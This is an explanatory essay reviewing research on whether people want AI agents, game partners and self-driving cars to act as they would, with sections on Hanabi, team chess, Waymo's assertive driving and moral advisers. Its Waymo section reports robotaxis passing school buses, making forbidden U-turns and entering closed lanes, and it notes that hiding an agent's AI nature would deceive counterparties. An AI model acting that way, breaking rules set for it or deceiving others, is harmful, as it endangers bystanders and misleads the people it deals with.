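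In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each way of dividing £10 in whole pounds was when the recipient can't refuse. They rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both a person and a model. But they rated eight of the eleven splits lower when the model made them, including the equal split, which scored 0.20 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. So people probably disapprove in part of leaving such a decision to a machine, whatever it decides.

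In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of over half the money if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such generosity seems unfair to the person the model represents. Participants found it as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on its user's behalf as for a person to reject one.

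### An adviser that seems rational

People may think highly of an AI's reasoning without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it with anyone.

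On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI adviser much higher than the human one for both rationality (5.82 versus 4.45) and trustworthiness (5.64 versus 4.35). But donations averaged £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice. These differences in donations were not statistically reliable, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The advice itself may explain this. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.7 and the humans' averaged £35.9. The AI wrote about eight times as many words, gave more facts and reasons, and supported the person's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It seemed more rational even though it recommended about the same donation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 trials.

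A user who has found the model's advice sensible might therefore be unpleasantly surprised by its choices if she let it decide. Nobody tested that, and the model might be more careful with a real user's money. But she can't assume that it will make the choice it would recommend to her.

### Do the findings conflict?

He and colleagues' subjects predicted that an AI would make choices close to their own. This is compatible with the finding that people consider machines very rational, because people can believe that an AI is rational without knowing which option it will pick. Most people presumably think their own choices are sensible, so someone who bets 30 tokens because it seems prudent can expect a rational AI to bet about 30 as well. Consistent with this, subjects who thought that AI makes better decisions than people projected their own choices onto it about as much as the others did.

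The average predictions also leaned slightly towards rationality. In the five problems that didn't involve sharing money, subjects expected the AI to bet more, wait more patiently, cooperate less and guess lower than people did. Each shift is towards the choice of a player who simply maximises her earnings, though in the first bet GPT-4o moved the other way.

The guessing games also conflict less than they seem to. A player who expects both opponents to pick x, and wants to hit the target exactly, should guess 4x/7. By that formula, the students' average guess of 29 against people implies that they expected each opponent to pick about 51, and their average of 23 against the models implies about 40. The US adults predicted 49 for the AI. The students expected more rational play from the models than from people, but on average nothing close to the equilibrium of 0. They also came mainly from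 quantitative subjects, so they may have thought harder about the game than most people would.

### What carries over to one's own agent

People judge an opponent differently from an agent that works for them. A player will guard against an AI opponent she thinks is ruthless, but a user may be glad that her own agent is ruthless. The fact that people accept a 10-cent offer more often when it comes from an AI is therefore weak evidence about whether a user would accept a strange purchase by her own agent.

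The experiment on predictions is the closest to delegation, since GPT-4o was choosing for a user, although not for the subjects themselves. The risk that people read their own tastes into an AI probably applies to newer models too. An agent that gives everyone the same answer can't suit people who want different things, and personalisation reduces the mismatch without removing it. Ellis and Huang's agents, which had seen 13 of a person's lottery choices, still got about a quarter of the new ones wrong.

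The studies of opponents are more useful for predicting how other people will treat a user's agent. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who received the resulting payments. Other players trusted it 62% of the time, compared with 74% for a person, and offered it about 6% less in the ultimatum game. Adapting the model to its user's answers to seven personality questions didn't help. Fu and colleagues also found that people offered less to an AI than to a person. A user may therefore blame an agent's judgement for a poor deal when the other side offered less because it was dealing with an AI.

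People often delegate anyway. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants handed over about 40% of their decisions, and slightly more when the other player wouldn't know they had done so. Players who didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards people. Hiding the AI might therefore get a user better terms, but it would deceive the other side.

An agent may also be more generous with its user's money than the user would be. GPT-4o gave a stranger 49 of 100 tokens, while people gave 27 and expected the AI to give 32. In Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, four of ten models were consistently more generous than people, and only five of the ten offered more when the recipient could refuse. Most users probably wouldn't think to limit gifts, because they expect the agent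 to be about as generous as they are. Before users hand over any money, a developer could show them a few sample decisions, including how much the agent would give away.

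## Hanabi and chess: partners whose strong moves look odd

An agent that gives away more of its user's money than she expected surprises her only after the decision is over. But if they take turns at a task, misunderstanding what the agent is doing can also lead her to make a mistake on her next turn. Researchers have studied this with cooperative games, where they can compare the team's score with the person's opinion of her partner.

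### A game of hints

Hanabi is a card game in which all the players win or lose together. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so she sees her partner's hand but not her own. The team builds five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in her partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The game ends if the team plays a third card wrongly.

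Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so players have to work out why their partner gave the hint. Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and a player learns that one of her cards is red. If she can see no red cards except the two on the pile, her card is equally likely to be any of the eight others. Only the two 3s are playable, so the hint taken literally gives her a 25% chance of playing the card successfully. But her partner can see the card, and probably wouldn't have used a hint token on it now unless it was playable. If both of them reason this way, she should play it.

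People rely heavily on such inferences. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 425 games between people on an online site. If the hints had conveyed only their literal content, 31.4% of the cards played would have failed, but only 5.3% did. Players on the site share a published set of conventions, so casual players probably do less well.

Fukushima and colleagues also examined older games in which people played with one of three AI partners. Based on the literal content of the hints, people took similar risks with each partner, but 34% of their plays failed with an agent called Outer and only 14% and 18% with the other two. Those two chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do next. The most informative hint is not always the most useful one. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand, but plays made straight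 after one failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other agents.

An agent that learns Hanabi by playing with copies of itself can develop private conventions that nobody else understands. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams of separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) warns that rigid conventions can also be a safety risk when people can't adapt to them.

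### Similar scores, different opinions

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) tested whether people would like a learned partner designed to avoid this problem. The agent, Other-Play, had achieved the best published results with unfamiliar AI partners. The other agent, SmartBot, followed rules written by a programmer. Each of 29 adults played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

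The team scores did not differ reliably, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. On average, they trusted and understood it more, felt that it understood them better, and thought it more reliable and the better player. Only mental workload showed no clear difference, partly because some people had given up on cooperating with Other-Play. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

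Some people preferred the partner they had scored much lower with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, which is difficult when a partner's moves fit no pattern they know. Other-Play was also trained to play with partners that had trained in the same way. Some versions of it use a colour hint to mean that the partner should discard her fifth card, which a person could discover only after watching many games.

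The experiment had 29 participants and used randomly shuffled decks, so it could have missed a modest difference in scores. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, announced that all 29 participants had reported a clear preference for SmartBot, but the paper's statistical tests cover averages rather than each participant's preference. The ratings also measure stated approval rather than acceptance, because participants could not choose a partner for further games.

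### What costs a partner its good name

In a larger experiment, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to learned agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that controls what an agent may read into its partner's past moves, so people don't object to learned agents as such. The two agents from the 2021 experiment received comparable teamwork ratings this time, so the earlier strong preference for SmartBot may have depended on having so many experienced players.

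Team score again predicted people's opinions of the agents poorly. Its correlation with the teamwork rating was 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. People seemed to react more to particular moves. Agents that more often discarded a card they knew to be playable got lower ratings. Each additional 0.1 percentage point in the frequency of this mistake went with a rating about 0.9 points lower on a 35-point scale.

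Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had information showing that the card wouldn't fit, so the complaint was justified. In the other 57%, the move wasn't a mistake of this kind, although it may have been bad for other reasons. A developer can remove the plain mistakes with a simple check, but sound moves that look like mistakes are harder to deal with.

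In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) found a similar dislike of a hard-to-read partner. Ninety-four students rated the cooperativeness of a human partner at 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 6, a rule-based agent at 3.7 and a learned agent at 2.4. The learned agent had trained with only one partner, and such agents tend to play badly with anyone else, so its low rating may reflect poor play as well as strange play.

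People can admire a strange move by an opponent but resent one by a partner. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016, commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake and later called it genius. A Hanabi player whose partner makes a strange move has to respond before she can see whether it was good. Ross Allen, one of the Lincoln Laboratory researchers, expects that people would trust the same agent more if it could explain its moves afterwards, but the Hanabi experiments didn't test this.

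### Predicting a person's next move

To choose moves that a person can build on, an agent needs some idea of what that person will do next. An ordinary chess engine looks for the move most likely to win, while the Maia engines predict the move that a human player with a given rating would make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes nine versions of Maia for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million online games between players in one narrow rating band.

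Unlike strong engines, Maia doesn't search ahead through possible replies, because searching made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Each version tested in detail did best on players rated close to those it had learned from, matching 51–53% of their moves. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves, and Stockfish, a conventional engine, at most 41%.

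When the researchers limited how far ahead the strong chess engine Stockfish could search, it played worse, but its moves were generally no closer to those of weak players. Similarly, Ge and colleagues found that less rational language models were only slightly more like people. More recent studies still use Maia as a benchmark. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports better predictions from a method that also models how players think.

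Maia is a mirroring agent for a whole class of players, so it copies their blunders along with their good moves. That makes it a poor choice for someone who wants to win, but a stronger engine can use it to anticipate a partner's mistakes.

### When the best move is a bad one

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in a form of team chess. A strong and a weak player share one side but can't consult each other, and a coin toss before each move decides which of them makes it.

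Suppose the strong player can sacrifice a knight to start an attack. If her side finds one difficult move on its next turn, it will win 90% of the time, and otherwise only 30%. She could instead exchange queens, which wins 75% of the time whoever moves next. She would always find the difficult move, but her partner would find it only 20% of the time. As each is equally likely to move next, the chance that someone finds it is

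0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

and the sacrifice wins with probability

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66.

The sacrifice is the best move for a player who will finish the game alone, but on this team it is nine percentage points worse than the exchange. It is better only if the partner would find the follow-up more than half the time. An engine that ignores its partner rates the sacrifice at 90% and plays it.

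Hamade and colleagues built three agents that allow for a weak partner. One accounts for who might make the next two moves and what each player would do. Another adds search to Maia, so it explores the game as a weak player would see it. The third is a version of Leela retrained on team games. Each agent was paired with a Maia rated 1100 and played against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. A rating of 1100 is lower than that of about four-fifths of players on the site. The table shows each agent's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win.

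| Strong partner | Team chess against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that considers who moves next | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Leela retrained on team games | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

The three agents' teams all beat Leela's, although Leela easily beat the agents in ordinary chess. A weaker engine is not always a better teammate for a weak player, as the last row shows. Maia moves as its partner would, and its team lost nearly every game. Copying the partner therefore worked much worse than ignoring the partner. The best agent predicted its partner's moves but still chose its own.

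That agent's moves lowered its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. Its weak partner's moves lowered the chance by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The agent's own moves were thus 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but its partner's moves were better than those of Leela's partner by four times that amount.

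Some of that gap came from tricking the weak player on the other side, which wouldn't help an agent that books flights. In tests by Hamade and colleagues, a version of the agent that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%, and one that only set traps scored 62.5%. The 57% score is the better guide to what an agent can gain by making its user's next step easier.

The agent also has to allow for its partner's style, not just her skill. Hamade and colleagues paired it with models of 23 individual players but had it predict each one's moves with the generic Maia closest in rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still reliably beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23. It lost, scoring 44%, when paired with a weakened Stockfish that was about as strong as the original partner but played very differently.

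Strong human players make similar allowances. In "hand and brain" chess, one player names a type of piece and the other decides how to move it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks an inferior move that suits the partner better.

### Teams with real people

The weak players in the 2024 chess experiments were all programs. Newer experiments with people, mostly in other tasks, suggest that an agent that takes its partner into account can improve scores without becoming less popular. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three AI partners. Teams whose AI predicted its partner's intentions averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the other two, and 48 people ranked that AI first. Because it also brought the highest scores, the experiment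 can't show whether people liked its moves or just the scores.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a similar result from 119 people. An agent that adapted to its partner's strategy achieved higher team scores than two alternatives, and people rated it above one of them for trust and smooth teamwork. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), scores also improved without a substantial drop in people's ratings of their AI teammate.

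People can win with an AI teammate and still be unenthusiastic about the partnership. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people playing chess with an AI teammate won 13 of 21 games and lost only four, but gave low ratings for satisfaction and teamwork. Those who won rated the teamwork higher than the rest did, but even their ratings were lukewarm.

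### Who has to act next

In these games, being predictable helps because the person has to continue from wherever the agent leaves her. The traveller with the connecting flight is in the same position, since the agent buys the ticket but she has to change planes. The recorded 4% chance of missing the connection is for travellers in general, but if she walks slowly and doesn't know the airport, hers might be 40%. The expected loss would then be $200, more than the $160 she saves, so the agent should buy the nonstop.

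An agent that finishes a task alone has much less reason to make such allowances. The agent that played best with a partner in the 2024 experiments scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, where it had no partner. If an agent rebalances a pension fund overnight, the order of its trades can look strange as long as the client gets the result she wants. Users may still value predictability for other reasons, such as moral trust or, when the agent drives a car, the safety of other road users.

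Many tasks fall between these two cases, because a person may have to check the agent's work or take over when it stops. A developer could let the agent work in its own way for most of the task but have it leave things in a state the user can understand wherever she may have to step in. For the pension fund, the agent could complete each group of related trades before pausing, so that a client who takes over in the morning doesn't find half of her bonds sold and nothing bought in their place.

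## Self-driving cars: whether passengers want their own driving style

A passenger in a self-driving car feels every move the car makes, though she doesn't have to respond with a move of her own, as a Hanabi player does. The car decides many times a minute how closely to follow, when to change lanes and how hard to brake. These decisions are far more common than dilemmas about whom to harm in an unavoidable crash, and they usually have several safe options. Engineers have often assumed that the car should choose among these options by copying its owner's driving, which would make it a mirroring agent.

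### Fifteen students and their own driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 15 students wanted an automated car to drive as they did. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator made of a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. The track included 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway. On a later day, the students watched as passengers while automated cars performed some of the same tasks in four styles. One car replayed the student's own driving and another replayed a different student's. The other two drove in an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded.

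The students didn't know that their own driving was among the four. Some people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy braking, so the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out wobbles. Students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored how defensive each drive was, using measurements such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed at junctions.

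On average, students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was statistically reliable in only two of the four test tasks: changing lanes while another car approached fast, and stopping at a light before a left turn. In an easier lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

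Students also tended to prefer whichever style they thought was theirs. Depending on the task, 80–93% gave their top rating to the style they considered closest to their own, but 46–67% were wrong about which style was theirs. Random guessing among the four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so they did only somewhat better than chance. After watching a replay of their own lane change, one student said, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

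People can therefore drive differently both from how they think they drive and from how they want to be driven. In this experiment, the way students thought they drove correlated closely with the style they preferred (0.86) but only loosely with how they actually drove (0.40). The students may have wanted a car that drove as they believed they did, or they may have liked a ride and concluded that it matched their own driving. In both cases, an owner could believe that a car copies her driving when it is more cautious than she is.

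The study had only 15 students, mostly aged 18 to 24, and the simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the braking. The main statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent, although each student had made several of them. Nine students preferred a style other than their own in at least one task, and the other six never did.

### What recordings of a driver leave out

One way to teach a car its owner's driving style is inverse reinforcement learning. The developer records the owner's driving, assumes that she drives in roughly the best way to achieve her goals, and infers those goals from the recordings. The car can then pursue the same goals on roads where she has never driven.

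Suppose she cares about two things when following another car: losing time and feeling uneasy. If the gap is h seconds, a longer gap costs her ah in time and a shorter one costs her b/h in unease. The total cost, ah + b/h, is lowest when

h = √(b/a).

If she keeps a gap of one second when driving, the car infers that a and b are equal. But as a passenger she can't brake for herself. If this makes every gap four times as unsettling, b is 4a and she wants a gap of two seconds. With more recordings of her driving, the car could estimate the one-second gap more precisely, but it would still follow too closely for her as a passenger. Past lottery choices can also mislead an agent, but at least the person made the same kind of choice that the agent now makes for them.

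Basu and colleagues conclude that developers need other kinds of input. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) proposes collecting feedback while the assistance system is active, because drivers may want the system to drive differently from how they do. It also criticises earlier work for measuring how well a model copied people's driving without checking whether they were satisfied. The match rates in the lottery experiments don't measure satisfaction either.

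Other designs let the passenger ask for a style. In *STAGE* (2026), she sets a number, and higher values make the car drive faster and overtake more. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines long-term preferences with short-term instructions to drive conservatively or aggressively. In its user study, people watched short clips and judged whether the driving matched the instruction. Their answers can show whether a style is recognizable, but not whether the passenger who asked for it would enjoy the ride. Still, a setting she can change during the trip has an advantage over a recording, because she can respond to what she feels without having to know how she drives.

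### A survey and a simulator that moves

In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed 352 people about how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive them. They scored the answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). On average, people wanted the car to drive more cautiously (0.38) than they said they drove themselves (0.48). The difference was larger for women (0.34 and 0.47) than for men (0.44 and 0.50).

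People who trusted AI or self-driving cars showed no significant difference between the two scores. Craig and Nojoumian infer that these people want a car that drives as they do. They may be right, but a test on a smaller group can also miss a real difference.

The survey supports the finding that people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, but it conflicts with another of Basu and colleagues' results. Survey respondents, whose actual driving was not measured, wanted a car to drive more cautiously than they thought they drove, whereas the students preferred a style close to the one they thought was their own. The two studies' different questions may explain the conflict. A person may know that she usually drives more than 5 mph over the limit, one of the survey's answer options, but be unable to recognise her own style from the passenger seat.

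In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) had 24 drivers ride through the same five miles of simulated English roads in three automated styles. They used the University of Leeds simulator, which moves so that passengers can feel the car brake and turn. Two of the styles were replays of human drives, one defensive and one aggressive. The third was a machine-learned controller trained on data from ten human drivers. Participants rated each ride for comfort and for naturalness, meaning how close it felt to their own driving.

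Both human drives seemed more natural than the machine-learned one, and the defensive drive was clearly the most comfortable. The aggressive drive and the machine-learned controller did not differ reliably in overall comfort, although the aggressive drive scored slightly better in ratings given during the drive. A style therefore isn't comfortable just because a human drove that way. The defensive drive changed speed more smoothly, while the machine-learned controller changed speed suddenly in at least one place. The researchers had trained the controller on little data and used simple controls to carry out its plans, so a better version might have scored higher.

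The people who scored highest for thrill-seeking on a questionnaire found the aggressive drive about as natural as the defensive one, but they were still much more comfortable with the defensive one. So even people who recognise an aggressive style as close to their own may not want to be driven that way.

In an earlier experiment by Hartwich and colleagues, which the Leeds researchers cite, drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured replays of their own driving, but drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. This is a counterexample to any rule that cars should be more cautious than their owners. Older people may drive slowly to allow for slower reactions and see no need for an automated car to do the same.

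### Waymo's assertive cars

Unlike the people in these simulators, passengers in a real taxi may be late for an appointment, and other people have to share the road with the taxi. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Its cars in San Francisco were known for being extremely polite, but *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that they had begun to drive more aggressively.

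Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in a busy city, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He also said that traffic rules can conflict. For example, a car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it also shouldn't block the road behind a stopped delivery truck. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymos now do too.

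Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown because they weren't agile enough. Now she takes them there, although they sometimes pass so close to other cars that it startles her. She became more willing to use them even though the ride became less comfortable in some ways. A simulator study that measures only comfort would not detect this change. She is one rider, and the article doesn't report how passengers responded in general.

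Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, preferred Waymo's old driving style. A Waymo had started accelerating while he was still on a crosswalk, as soon as he had passed the front of the car. Another resident, Cossette Drossler, had mixed feelings. She doesn't want to wait behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street, and she rolls through stop signs herself when she thinks it is safe. But she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when rolling through is safe.

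Some people excuse a habit in themselves but not in a machine. Michigan Public (2024) reported on a passenger whose robotaxi signalled a left turn and then didn't make it. He said he did that kind of thing all the time, but had expected the robot to be perfect.

### Which incidents the change explains

Bindley's article describes several apparent traffic violations by Waymo cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw one make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it and pulled the car over. Another changed lanes without signalling. A friend of Drossler's reported seeing one roll through a stop, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents.

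In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with Bindley, the host attributed illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres to the change in programming, "according to the company". Bindley's article supports a weaker claim. Waymo confirmed that it had made the cars more assertive, but nobody showed that the earlier software would have obeyed the sign in San Bruno. Some complaints also predate the article. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a *Washington Post* columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop for him at a crosswalk. Showing that the change caused more violations would require comparing their frequency on similar roads before and after the update.

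Incidents that led to public anger are also not evidence about the new driving style unless an investigation links them to it. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that residents called for stricter regulation after a Waymo killed a popular neighbourhood cat in October 2025. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

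### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Regulators have since intervened several times. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix that it said it had already installed. On 9 November 2026, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened afterwards.

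Waymo has also had repeated trouble with roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall in 2026. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) counts at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software. A few days later, three Waymos drove into lanes closed for construction.

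California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department also cited an incident on another freeway, where a driver's video showed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions at the construction site. It also restricted its freeway service in other states while it reviewed the cars' performance. On 19 November, it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

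These failures may be unrelated to assertiveness. A timid driver who doesn't recognise that a lane is closed will also enter it. The attempt to pass the police looks more assertive, but the car may also have failed to recognise what the officers were doing.

### What the crash figures can settle

Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It calculated that they had about 185 crashes causing injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,026 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also calculated reductions of 95% in crashes causing serious injury or death, 93% in injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 86% in those involving cyclists.

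*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to December 2024, their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The researchers read the reports of each crash and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The data exclude freeways and end almost a year before Bindley's article, so they can't be used to judge how assertive driving has affected crash rates.

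Waymo's own figures are more recent. In Bindley's article, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and by June 2026 the reduction had grown to 95%. Since both figures are cumulative, serious crashes were probably less frequent in the later miles than in the earlier ones, unless Waymo changed the comparison or the mix of roads. This is some evidence that more assertive driving didn't cause a large increase in serious injuries, though the figures don't measure whether it frightened pedestrians.

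Crash figures also don't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects society to demand that robotaxis be judged incident by incident.

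### Passengers, other road users and regulators

Passengers choose to ride in the car, benefit when it saves time, and can use another service if they dislike its driving style. Pedestrians on a crosswalk haven't agreed to any of this and gain nothing from a quicker trip. They also have to predict the car's movements without being able to ask about them or make eye contact with a driver.

Other drivers change what they do in response to an automated car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) asked people about driving near automated cars during merges. Some found the cars aggressive, and one said an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Of 13 participants, seven said they responded by driving more cautiously, and five said they took the initiative. A hesitant car can therefore confuse people as much as an aggressive one, which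 partly supports Waymo's case for confident driving.

Emergency workers worry about problems that passengers may never notice. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators have to consider all these people and decide whether the company can fix a fault it knows about. California acted after Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones despite the company's earlier corrections.

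A driving habit can seem harmless to the driver and still be a bad one for self-driving cars to copy. Suppose a driver has a one in ten million chance of injuring a pedestrian she has overlooked each time she rolls through a stop sign. If she does this five times a day, she would injure someone about once in 5,500 years, so she would conclude from experience that it is safe. If 4,488 robotaxis each did it 200 times a day, they would injure someone about every 11 days. Their passengers would save a few seconds per stop, and most would never see an accident.

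The robotaxis pose the same risk at each stop as the driver does, and a city full of people with her habit would cause just as many injuries per stop. But a regulator can't retrain all those people at once, whereas a company can change its whole fleet with a software update, so it is reasonable to hold the fleet to a stricter standard than people apply to themselves.

Other human habits are worth copying. If a car goes around a stopped delivery truck when no one is coming the other way, its passenger and the drivers behind it all benefit. A developer could let passengers choose how gently the car brakes or how large a gap it leaves, above a safe minimum, since any added travel time falls mostly on them. That setting shouldn't affect whether the car stops for school buses and pedestrians, however aggressively the passenger drives her own car.

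## Moral dilemmas: trust in machines that weigh consequences

In a moral dilemma, people disagree about what to do even when they know all the facts, and an agent that acts for someone may have to take a side. Philosophers illustrate the disagreement with two invented cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills him.

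Utilitarians judge an action only by its consequences for everyone's welfare, so in both cases they choose one death over five. In rule-based (deontological) theories, rights and duties also matter, such as the duty not to kill. Someone who holds such a theory may divert the trolley, because the death on the side track is a side effect, but refuse to push the man, because she would be using his death as a means to save the five.

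Rational choice, in the sense of consistency, leaves open what a person values, so it doesn't require the utilitarian answer, even though the arithmetic can make that answer look like the rational one. Suppose someone counts each death as −1 and adds −k if she kills a person as a means. Pushing the man is then worth −1 − k and doing nothing is worth −5, so she pushes him only if k is below 4. A utilitarian has k = 0. Someone with k = 50 refuses to kill one person to save five but would do it to save 100. Both maximise expected utility. An absolute ban on killing, with an infinite k, does break the rule of Continuity, because no gamble with any risk of killing, however small, could be as good as letting the five die. That is an objection to absolute bans, but it doesn't show that k should be 0.

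### The same advice from a person and a machine

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies of how utilitarian advice affects trust, with a total of 2,604 people in the UK.

In the first study, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas and saw a different adviser's recommendation on each. The two advisers were either both human experts or both AI systems. One dilemma involved killing someone as a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong even when it has good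 consequences.

People trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI for other issues, and they put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. They trusted the rule-based adviser more when the killing was a means to an end, and the utilitarian adviser more when it was a side effect. This partly reflects their own views, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42% in the means-to-an-end dilemmas.

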